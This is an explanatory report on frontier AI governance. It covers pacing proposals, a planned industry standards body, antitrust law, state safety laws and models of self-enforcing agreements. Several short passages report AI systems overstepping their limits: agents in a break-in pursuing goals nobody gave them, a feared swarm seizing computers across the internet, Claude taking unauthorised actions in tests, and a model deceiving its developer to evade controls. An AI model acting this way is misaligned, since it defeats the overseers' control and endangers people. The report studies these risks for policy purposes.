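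The second step, coordination among developers in democratic countries, would set common standards and limit what Amodei calls "unchecked AI progress." Holland & Knight, an American law firm, describes one form this could take. If a model could break into software on its own at a certain success rate, its developer would need specified safety certificates before training it further or releasing it. Developers could also agree to limits on computing power, the design of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. For the third step, agreements with authoritarian governments, Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls while it negotiates with China.

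Two developments had changed Amodei's mind about slowing down. AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement), and in the Hugging Face break-in, hundreds of agents had pursued a goal nobody gave them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could seize control of computers across the whole internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety research before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. These are one executive's estimates, and he didn't show how he arrived at the timeframes.

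In November Amodei gave an early outline of a federal law with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The first three would give the government information about developers' work, and the last two would restrict that work. He said Anthropic had taken some steps towards all five without waiting for a law.

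Making the second step law would remove its main legal problem. A company that slows down because a statute requires it has made no agreement with its rivals, so its customers can't accuse it of conspiracy. But a company can join a voluntary body this year, while Congress may take years to pass a law, or never pass one.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

For a while the White House seemed ready to carry out the government's part of Hassabis's plan. Three days after he published it, Bloomberg reported that officials were reviewing a FINRA-style proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations. Stan reported that a draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by the technology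 news site The Information, attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg and from Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

The three companies had been talking before Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that they were working on a version of Hassabis's idea. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. None of the three appears to have announced that it has opened.

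李 lists four planned functions for the authority: supporting outside testing of models before release, setting rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spelling out how companies should carry out their existing promises, and certifying auditors. This is more than the Frontier Model Forum does, since it identifies good practice but doesn't certify auditors. It is less than Hassabis proposed. Stan noted that the companies had not set out any enforcement powers, and without the federal government the authority can't keep a model that fails testing off the market.

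The working group has not decided who should do the testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already tests some frontier models. Some members of the group doubt that CAISI has the resources for increasingly complicated tests and want the proposed authority to run its own as well. Other members have not yet agreed, and nobody has decided how CAISI and the authority would divide the work. Duplicate tests would waste computing power and the time of scarce experts. But if the companies' own body became the main tester, it might pass a model that CAISI would have failed, and the public would have no easy way of knowing which result to trust.

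Membership is also unsettled. The group doesn't expect its first evaluations to include Meta or the many developers of open-source models, though the standards could apply to them later if their models crossed the threshold. In the earlier example of six developers, members gained from a joint delay only once four developers had joined it. Real costs will differ from those in the example, but the authority has three founders and would face the same difficulty. If Meta and xAI stay out, the founders would bear the cost of any demanding rule and lose customers to their competitors.

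The people under discussion for chief executive, chair and other posts come from both political parties. They include Sriram Krishnan, who advised President Trump on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who led President Biden's science policy office; Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; and David Friedberg, an investor. The candidates for scientific adviser are Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group hadn't formally approached everyone on the list. Barnes and Christiano have unusual expertise, but they also show how hard it is to find experts without ties to the industry. The authority could certify METR as an auditor, and Christiano has a role at one of the authority's founders.

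A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical of the effort, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation mainly to respond to public worry. That may be unfair to the people designing this one. A certification system for auditors would be useful even without the power to punish, because investors, insurers and governments could ask for a certified audit.

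### What American antitrust law forbids

Antitrust law, which Europeans call competition law, stops rivals from agreeing not to compete. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would ban almost every contract, so the Supreme Court has interpreted it to cover only unreasonable restraints. Some agreements, such as price fixing and bare agreements to restrict output, are so harmful to competition that they are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without looking at their actual effects. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

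Suppose four developers agree in January to hold back their next models until July. Without the agreement, each would have released its model in April. A subscriber who would have valued the better model at an extra $5 a month loses $15 over the three months. For 20 million such subscribers, the loss is $300 million, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their damages, or $900 million. If the court treated the agreement as a bare output restriction, the developers couldn't defend it by showing that the delay had made a disaster less likely.

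Amodei's case for coordinated pacing depends on customers being unable to switch to a company that is moving faster. An antitrust lawyer would find the deal suspect for the same reason and see those customers as victims of a cartel.

Now suppose that Google's testers discover a series of prompts that makes several companies' models write working malware. Google sends its rivals the prompts, a way to recognise people using them, and a filter that blocks them. Each company decides for itself whether to install the filter and when to release its next model. Users get safer products and lose nothing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, which both enforce federal antitrust law, addressed a close equivalent in a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity. According to an analysis on the legal website Mondaq, the agencies thought that properly designed sharing of technical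 threat information, such as attack signatures and defensive measures, was unlikely to raise concerns. They distinguished it from sharing prices, output, costs or business strategy. Google would run a much greater antitrust risk if it also told its rivals that it planned to hold its next model until May and asked about their plans.

Capability checkpoints fall somewhere between these examples. Companies often write technical standards together, and a court would probably weigh the benefits of a test that each developer was free to use or ignore. A promise that no member will release a model until it passes is closer to a limit on output. Holland & Knight stress that the form of an agreement matters a great deal, so a deal to fund safety research jointly but let each company set its own timetable would be much easier to defend in court than a deal to slow down. The federal National Cooperative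 Research and Production Act protects joint research, but only partially, according to the firm.

Safety is a weaker antitrust defence than non-lawyers might expect. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had barred its members from competing on price when bidding for work, arguing that low bids would lead to careless designs and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had chosen competition, and an industry couldn't excuse a restraint by claiming that competition itself was harmful. A developer who argues that competition makes AI dangerous would be making much the same claim.

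Encouragement from the White House wouldn't protect the companies either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies said that federal officials had known about and approved of their scheme to support petrol prices. The Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity. Officials may have told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards, but the companies would still be legally responsible for what they agreed.

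An unsupervised private body also faces legal risk when it punishes people, and the stronger its penalties are, the harder they are to defend. In the 1930s American dress designers formed a guild to stop shops from selling copied designs. The guild ran its own hearings, fined members who broke its rules and organised a boycott of shops that wouldn't cooperate. The Supreme Court ruled in 1941 that this was illegal, partly because the guild had taken on powers that belonged to government. If the members of an AI authority jointly refused to sell computing power to a developer that ignored its rules, the developer's lawyers would cite this case.

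### The lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei published his essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's company, also known as xAI). They filed in the federal court for Northern California and want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). They claim that the companies agreed to slow AI development and so reduced the value of those subscriptions. Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he made them. They also cite the July statement by employees of frontier developers (Huamani, 2026).

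The plaintiffs complain that the four companies took a "shortcut" by replacing individual responsibility with collective restraint. They don't object to a single company slowing down for safety. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) noted that they also don't oppose requests to Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, and ETV Bharat adds that they accept requests for an antitrust exemption. Even the plaintiffs therefore leave room for joint pacing if a government authorises it.

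None of the four companies had commented by the day after the filing, and the claims remain allegations. To win, the plaintiffs must first prove that an agreement existed. Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei about the need to pace the frontier, but he did not promise to hold back a product. His post set no date and no limit on computing power, and Amodei had said publicly that some forms of coordination would need government support. The later releases also don't look much like the result of a pact, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within nine days in November. The plaintiffs could answer that all three might have come out sooner without an agreement. They could also demand records of the private talks on a standards body, which may reveal more than anything on social media.

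The suit could discourage cooperation even if it fails. Antitrust cases are slow and expensive, and lawyers who have seen four companies sued over an essay and some posts will tell their clients to say less to competitors. The plaintiffs might reply that antitrust law is meant to discourage such cooperation between competitors.

### Exemption or guidance

Amodei had anticipated the antitrust problem. He said the government could help by mediating between companies, or at least by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times. Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but didn't think developers had to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work.

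Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an exemption. Ferguson of the FTC was responding to the idea when he made his remark about "moat digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law already allows enough cooperation on safety, and said any frontier developer with a concern could have a meeting. His department is reportedly considering new guidance. According to Mondaq, two former officials who were much tougher on technology companies take a similar view of the law. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, said existing statutes contain no exception for AI. Jonathan Kanter, who once held Woodward's post, argued that genuine safety work needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it.

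Guidance is easier to get than an exemption but protects companies less. Under the Justice Department's business review process, companies describe a plan and the department says whether it currently intends to challenge it. A favourable letter would reassure companies about the department but wouldn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. A judge hearing their case might still find its reasoning persuasive. An agency can't create an exemption itself, so full protection would have to come from Congress.

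Specialists mostly side with the officials. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts in November how the law should treat competing AI firms that agree to slow or coordinate new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition. Another thought judges shouldn't weigh safety against lost competition at all, because the engineers' case arguably forbids it and because advocates of other social goals would soon demand the same treatment. The survey discussed an exemption only as a possibility and named no bill to create one. The Chamber chose the experts, so their answers don't measure opinion across the profession, but their agreement with officials of both parties makes an early exemption unlikely.

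Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an exemption "a ruse". That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's narrow request and his later call for a law that would also bind Anthropic. But a narrow waiver can grow, because competitors who may lawfully discuss how dangerous a coming model is will find it hard to avoid learning when it will be released.

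Guidance would probably be enough for most of what the Standards Authority plans to do. Incident reports, auditor certification and shared tests can all go ahead while each company decides its own release dates. A coordinated slowdown, the strongest power in Hassabis's proposal, would mean companies no longer set those dates independently, so a national body will need a statute before it can safely use that power.

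### The European rule

Even with American permission, companies that sell worldwide would still have to comply with EU competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition within the EU's market, including those that limit or control "technical development". The rule can apply to companies based elsewhere if their agreement affects competition in Europe. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide yearly turnover.

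Article 101 also exempts an agreement if it improves production or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains only the restrictions it needs, and leaves substantial competition in place. In 1999 the Commission applied an earlier version of this exemption to companies that sold over 90% of Europe's washing machines. They had agreed to stop making the models that used the most electricity. The agreement reduced consumer choice, but the Commission accepted that buyers would save on electricity bills and that everyone would benefit from less pollution.

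Developers could argue that a pacing agreement resembles the washing-machine deal, since subscribers would share in the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe. They would find it harder to meet the condition about necessary restrictions, because they would have to show why each company couldn't reach the same level of safety alone and why the delay had to be as long as it was. They would also have to judge for themselves whether the agreement met the conditions, because companies no longer apply to the Commission for clearance in advance.

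A more recent case, however, shows that rivals who meet to discuss safety can agree on too little of it, and their customers may not find out for years. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although all three had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the arrangement.

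### Rules written by the largest companies

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, but objected to who was writing them and whose interests they served. Some people in the industry told The Information they had similar fears about the Standards Authority, and thought that open-source developers in particular might have no say in its standards.

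This could happen even if the founders had good intentions. Suppose the required tests and audits cost $20 million for each model. A company with a yearly revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it, while a newcomer with $100 million would spend 20%. Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier would spare the newcomer at first, but the newcomer would face these costs just as it caught up with the leaders. The choice of tests can also favor some developers over others. No open-weight model can satisfy a reasonable-sounding rule that developers must be able to withdraw a dangerous model at any time. That might be a good reason to restrict open weights or a convenient way to remove free competitors, but the companies writing the rule would profit either way.

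Government supervision deals with this most directly. The SEC has to approve most of FINRA's rules, and brokers can appeal to it when FINRA punishes them. An AI supervisor could likewise strike out rules that raised costs without reducing risk, and hear appeals from developers that failed a test. Supervision also strengthens a body's legal position. North Carolina let a board made up mostly of practising dentists regulate dentistry, and the board told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the US Supreme Court refused to give the board immunity from antitrust law because the state hadn't actively supervised it. The case concerned state power, so it wouldn't decide a dispute over a federal AI body, but it shows that judges distrust companies that regulate their own competitors.

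A supervisor could also abuse its power. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, wants independent standards and audits instead of a regulator under White House control. An administration with that control could delay the model of a company that had criticised it, or approve an ally's too easily. Giving commissioners fixed terms and requiring them to publish reasons for each decision would make that harder. They would also need their own engineers to avoid relying on the industry's account of its models. The doubts about CAISI's resources suggest that this would cost much more than the federal government spends now.

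Open membership looks like the simplest answer to Gomez, because a company with a vote is harder to shut out, but it can fail badly when membership is cheap. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, whose electrical code many American states and cities adopt as law, was about to approve plastic conduit for wiring in buildings. Makers of steel conduit signed up some 230 new members and sent them to the annual meeting, where the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court later let stand a plastics manufacturer's antitrust claim against one of the steel companies. An AI authority could avoid packed meetings by limiting each corporate group to one vote or by leaving technical decisions to an expert panel. Neither change would help a small developer pay for its tests, so the large members would need to cover part of the cost through their fees.

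Outside board members would have more influence if they formed a majority and someone other than the founders appointed them. Hassabis's proposal includes independent experts on the board but doesn't say how many seats they would hold or who would choose them. Even with a majority, they would depend on the staff for information and on the companies for money. A fee fixed by law would help, since the companies couldn't cut the budget after an embarrassing test. The authority could also publish its failed tests and dissenting opinions, with dangerous details removed, so outsiders could judge whether it treated its founders more gently than their rivals.

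These remedies work better together. Outside directors can expose an unfair rule, but they can't force a majority of companies to drop it, whereas a supervisor can. The three companies first sought supervision and failed to get it. Until it exists, they could make the charge of capture less plausible by letting CAISI define a frontier model, because that definition determines which of their competitors must pay for the tests.

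## The case for local rules and voluntary coalitions

Three American states had passed safety laws for frontier developers while the founders of the Standards Authority were still discussing who should run it. Supporters of local rules and voluntary coalitions cite these laws as proof that nobody has to wait for Congress or a treaty. They also think developers have more reason to be careful than advocates of a central body assume.

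### Three state laws

State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 53 on 7 January 2025, and the governor signed it on 29 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026, less than a year after Wiener introduced it.

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and places its strictest requirements on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. For each new model, large developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and explain how much outside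 evaluators were involved.

The framework has to cover models that a company uses only internally, and the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from that use, normally every three months. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents and may not punish safety staff who warn the authorities about serious dangers.

California requires large AI developers to comply with their own safety frameworks. If a developer doesn't, the state's attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million per violation. The state can therefore enforce a company's safety promises without writing the technical rules itself.

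New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Pritzker said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had so far been unwilling, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). The three laws are very similar apart from the Illinois audit, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

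| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028 |
| Main duties fall on | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | The same | The same |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
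| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A few states can set rules for the whole country because developers sell the same models everywhere and cannot easily publish a safety framework only for Californians. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, describes the result as a "de facto national compliance standard" in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Another firm, Crowell & Moring, reaches much the same conclusion in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

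But the penalties are small. California's legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million while amending the bill, according to a State Assembly analysis. Even the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties takes in $1 million in less than a day, and a company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes it in about every 26 minutes. Several violations at once would cost more, and bad publicity might add to the cost, but SB 53 doesn't give any official the power to block a release.

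California's duty to report incidents is also narrow. Most of the incidents developers must report involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. If nobody was injured, a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might have to be reported only if the model had deceived its developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a higher risk of catastrophe.

Companies can also keep their binding promises modest. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI at thezvi, notes that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for SB 53 alongside its main safety policy. He takes this as proof that a developer will, if necessary, submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". The Illinois audits could catch a company that ignores its framework, but they may find nothing wrong if the framework itself is weak.

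Other critics object to the number of laws. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an emerging patchwork of state rules. According to Lawfare, start-ups dispute that the revenue threshold spares them the burden. Congress could also override all three laws.

### Many centres of authority

Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist, found that people often manage shared resources well without private ownership or a central government in charge. She shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for this work. In Alanya, on the Turkish coast, about 100 fishermen had been fighting over the best places to fish. Their cooperative drew up a list of fishing spots, and each September the fishermen drew lots for them. Each day every boat moved one spot east until January, and one spot west after that, so everyone had a turn at the best places. Anyone who cheated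 would have to take another fisherman's spot, and that fisherman would be there to object.

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom compared arrangements that had lasted, some for centuries, with others that had failed, and identified eight principles behind the lasting ones. Frontier developers meet some of these principles, but rarely in full.

| Ostrom's principle | How far frontier developers meet it |
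|---|---|
| Clear limits on the resource and who may use it | Partly. State laws define a frontier developer, but anyone can run an open-weight model |
| Rules that suit local conditions and share the burden fairly | Partly. Each developer writes its own framework, so the burdens differ |
| A say in the rules for those who must live under them | Yes for developers; the public has a say only through its lawmakers |
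| Monitors who are users themselves or answer to the users | Weakly. Some developers admit evaluators, but rivals can't watch one another's training |
| Penalties that start small and grow | In New York and Illinois; the Frontier Model Forum has none |
| Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | No |
| Freedom from government interference in organising | Mostly, though antitrust law makes a joint slowdown risky |
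| For larger systems, small bodies nested within bigger ones | Partly. States have laws, but there is no comparable federal law or treaty above them |

Monitoring is the most serious gap. The fishermen could check on one another from their boats, but a developer can't see into a rival's data centre. Embedded evaluators could help, but Mowshowitz reports that developers haven't given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Group size also matters. Ostrom's cases involved between 50 and 15,000 people, who mostly expected to go on living beside one another. There are far fewer frontier developers, but their models could harm people all over the world.

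Ostrom later applied her ideas to climate change in a 2009 paper for the World Bank, *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change*. In a polycentric system, many centres of authority make rules at different levels. Ostrom argued that cities, states and companies could start cutting emissions at once instead of simply waiting for a worldwide treaty. Many had their own reasons to do so, such as cleaner air and lower energy bills. They would try different policies, learn from the results and come to trust others who were also making an effort. Ostrom did not think that local efforts made a treaty unnecessary, and she warned that emissions could move to places with weaker rules.

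Supporters of local AI rules can point to a similar process among the states. The Illinois law draws heavily on those of California and New York, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), but adds an audit requirement. If the audits cost a lot and find little, Illinois can repeal the requirement before other states make the same mistake. If a world body ordered the same audits, every developer would have to pay for them, and none would be left unaudited for comparison. California's law also allows for correction by requiring a state department to recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model.

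SB 53 also bars cities and counties from making their own rules about catastrophic risks from frontier developers, so even California's legislators thought that some rules could be too local. Supporters of state rules need to explain why states should make these rules but cities and counties shouldn't. The best reason is probably expertise, since a city council could hardly judge whether a model might help someone make a virus.

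Trial and correction works well when mistakes are small and their effects show up quickly. But even one catastrophe would be too many, so states can't compare safety laws by counting catastrophes. They would have to learn from near misses and audit reports, and so far the three laws are too similar for states to learn much by comparing them. The main experiment, the Illinois audit, doesn't start until 2028, and self-improving AI may already have arrived by then.

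AI accidents also add up differently from emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide that California avoids helps the climate by the same amount whatever Texas does. Now suppose that each of six developers has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, and that careful work would reduce it to 1%. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

- 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%, if all six are careless
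- 1 − (0.99⁵ × 0.8), or about 24%, if five are careful
- 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6%, if all six are careful.

With these invented figures, five developers could remove most of the danger without waiting for the sixth, which is a good argument for acting early. But most of the remaining danger would then come from one company that neither the other five nor their home states could control. Amodei makes a similar point in InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on his November proposals. He says that a single company that abandons its voluntary commitments can put the public at risk.

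### Leading by example

Amodei thinks that one careful company can change the others. In what he calls a "race to the top", a company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and competition pushes its rivals to adopt it. His best example is hiring. He writes that when someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. Any company can also adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes.

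Embedded evaluators are the clearest recent case of a voluntary commitment spreading between labs. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on the day Amodei made it. A few days later Zuckerberg called independent evaluators "industry best practice", although he opposed a coordinated slowdown (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). He said Meta already used them in several areas, so Anthropic's promise may not be the reason for his support.

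Anthropic had also slowed down on its own over the summer. The company paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work after Claude took unauthorised actions during tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each team had to meet security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs.

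On 30 November Amodei announced a longer delay, of at least six weeks. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next flagship model from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour fits human values and intentions. He said that no security incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January (WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

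UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic was using the time for safety and security work. It had moved dozens of engineers to this work from expanding its models' abilities, and more than 100 other employees were due to follow. The company was training sensitive models on isolated computers to make them harder to steal, and had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. It was also continuing smaller research projects, which would make up for part of the lost time.

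Anthropic also plans to try waiting 14 days after it finishes training an advanced model before using that model in research to improve later ones. This slows the loop in which each model helps build its successor. If a generation took 120 days and little useful work happened during the wait, the cycle would be about 12% longer.

Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days, which would lengthen the same cycle by 50% to 75%. The difference shows how much less a company may be willing to do alone than under a rule that also binds its rivals.

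According to WSOC-TV, Amodei called even a six-week delay "substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors didn't seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but they had been on the market for only eleven days, and one day's trading can't settle how investors viewed the delay.

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's example also speeds up the AI race. The company stays at the front of development to lead by example, which encourages others to build more powerful models as well as copy its safety practices. Amodei concedes that a leading company accelerates the field, though it also has more influence over its rivals. He adds that the race to the top still works, less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz takes this to mean that a company could set a safety example from second place. He also considers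 the standard Anthropic sets far too low, so he thinks the safety gained is too small to justify the extra speed.

Anthropic's pace of development supports this objection. The company invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff, and METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if a six-week delay stopped all progress, the remaining 46 weeks of the year would bring about as much improvement as 92 weeks did at the old rate. Amodei could reply that without Anthropic, rivals would have set a similar pace with more dangerous models. Nobody can observe that alternative, so the net effect of his strategy is very hard to judge.

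A company can also abandon a voluntary commitment. In early 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research, partly because an executive saw little sense in unilateral commitments when competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the summer's slowdowns were a good first step but that the frontier needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". Amodei thinks that only a law can ensure wide compliance. He defends leading by example as something a company can do before that law exists, perhaps showing legislators that the law's rules are workable.

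### Customers and lawsuits

Zuckerberg has more faith in ordinary business incentives. "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them", he wrote in a September post quoted in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for its user. He expects trust and alignment to become the most important differences between competing agents, so a company that neglects them would lose customers.

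Mark Zuckerberg said that developers face "significant liability" if their models cause harm, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). As evidence, he cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to wait. Jensen Huang of Nvidia similarly thinks companies should pause if they find that a product is unsafe, but otherwise "run as fast as they can".

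The argument works best for harm to customers. If an agent deletes its user's files or spends their money without permission, the user will notice and may switch to a competitor. But a model that does exactly what a criminal asks can endanger other people while being aligned with that customer. Customers also have little influence over internal work, such as the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, because they can't judge a model they haven't seen.

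Lawsuits could make developers pay for harm to strangers, but only up to what the companies are worth. Suppose a catastrophe would cost the world $1 trillion and the developer responsible could pay at most $100 billion. A safeguard that lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point is worth $10 billion to the world but saves the developer only $1 billion in expected damages. If the safeguard costs $4 billion, a developer that considers only its own liability won't buy it. Insurance would help only if the developer had to buy enough of it. Victims may also be unable to prove which model an attacker used, especially if it was open-weight and the attacker ran it in private.

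Amodei and Mowshowitz want to keep liability but think it can't ensure safety alone. Karpf has less confidence in the market. He considers an outright race for market share and investors' money "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes", and he wants regulation to change what companies gain from racing. Zuckerberg is right that a developer can slow down without a treaty or a cartel, as Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have done, but each decided for itself when to stop and start again.

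### When local action is enough

Local rules and voluntary coalitions only work when there are few actors, since a small group can agree more easily and will notice when a member stops cooperating. Fairly few companies build frontier models now because training them costs so much. As chips and training methods improve, more companies will be able to build models as dangerous as today's, though there may still be only a few companies at the frontier.

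The companies' conduct also has to be visible. Job candidates can reward careful developers only if they can tell which ones are careful, and a state can't punish a breach it doesn't know about. Published frameworks, audits and evaluators make conduct easier to see, but developers control much of what outsiders can learn about how models are trained and used internally.

Finally, most of the harm must fall on whoever causes it. This is largely true when poor security lets a thief copy a model, because the developer loses an asset that may have cost billions to build. It is much less true when a model helps someone make a biological weapon.

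## When an agreement among rivals holds without a ruler

Frontier developers, or the governments they answer to, can promise one another to take costly precautions even if no court or regulator can enforce the promise. Economists call an agreement self-enforcing if every party does better by staying in and complying than by leaving, given how the others would react. The economist Scott Barrett worked out when environmental treaties meet this condition in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). He found that such agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource they want to protect.

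Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, reduced the theory to a model simple enough to work through by hand. He wrote it for countries and warned against applying it to companies, which can often sign enforceable contracts. But a court is unlikely to enforce a contract in which rivals agree to delay their products, so developers planning a joint slowdown are in much the same position as countries.

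### Six developers and one precaution

Suppose that six equal developers can each take a precaution, such as holding back a finished model for more tests. Each precaution costs the developer taking it 8, and the lower risk of an accident is worth 3 to each of the six, including that developer. (These numbers differ from the earlier example so that no group exactly breaks even.) If *z* developers take the precaution, each of them earns 3*z* − 8, and each of the others earns 3*z*.

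A developer that took the precaution alone would earn 3 − 8 = −5. Whatever the other five do, a developer earns 5 more by skipping it, so without an agreement nobody takes it and everyone earns 0. If all six took it, each would earn 18 − 8 = 10.

If some of the rivals form a pact, its members decide together whether to take the precaution, and they keep their word. In a pact of two, each member would lose 2 by taking it, so neither does. Members of larger pacts gain by taking it.

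| Members | Each member earns | Each outsider earns | A member that left would earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 9 |
| 5 | 7 | 15 | 12 |
| 6 | 10 | – | 15 |

Only the pact of three is stable. If one member left, the other two would stop taking the precaution, and the one that left would get 0 instead of 1. No outsider wants to join, because its gain would fall from 9 to 4. In a larger pact, the remaining members would continue after a departure, so a member gains by leaving. The stable size is the smallest at which the members' combined precautions are worth more to each member than one precaution costs. Here that size is three, because 3 times the membership must exceed 8. The pact of three produces a total gain of 30 for the industry, half of what full membership would produce, and 27 of that goes to outsiders.

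Barrett also found that large pacts tend to be stable when they are worth little. If the precaution cost 17 instead of 8, a pact of six would hold because, if one left, the other five would each lose 2 by continuing, but each of the six would gain only 1 from the pact. If the cost fell to 4, full membership would be worth 14 to each developer, but the stable pact would shrink to two.

Developers need no pact when each would gain by taking the precaution alone. Suppose it also stops thieves from copying the model, so that it's worth 9 to the developer that takes it and still 3 to each of the others. The developer then gains at least 1 by acting, whatever its rivals do. Enforcement is unnecessary once this private benefit exceeds 8.

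The limit of three also appears in more complicated models. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) reports that if each further cut in emissions costs a country more than the last, a standard model of climate treaties predicts at most three members, however large the benefits. Economists have called this a paradox because real treaties are often much larger.

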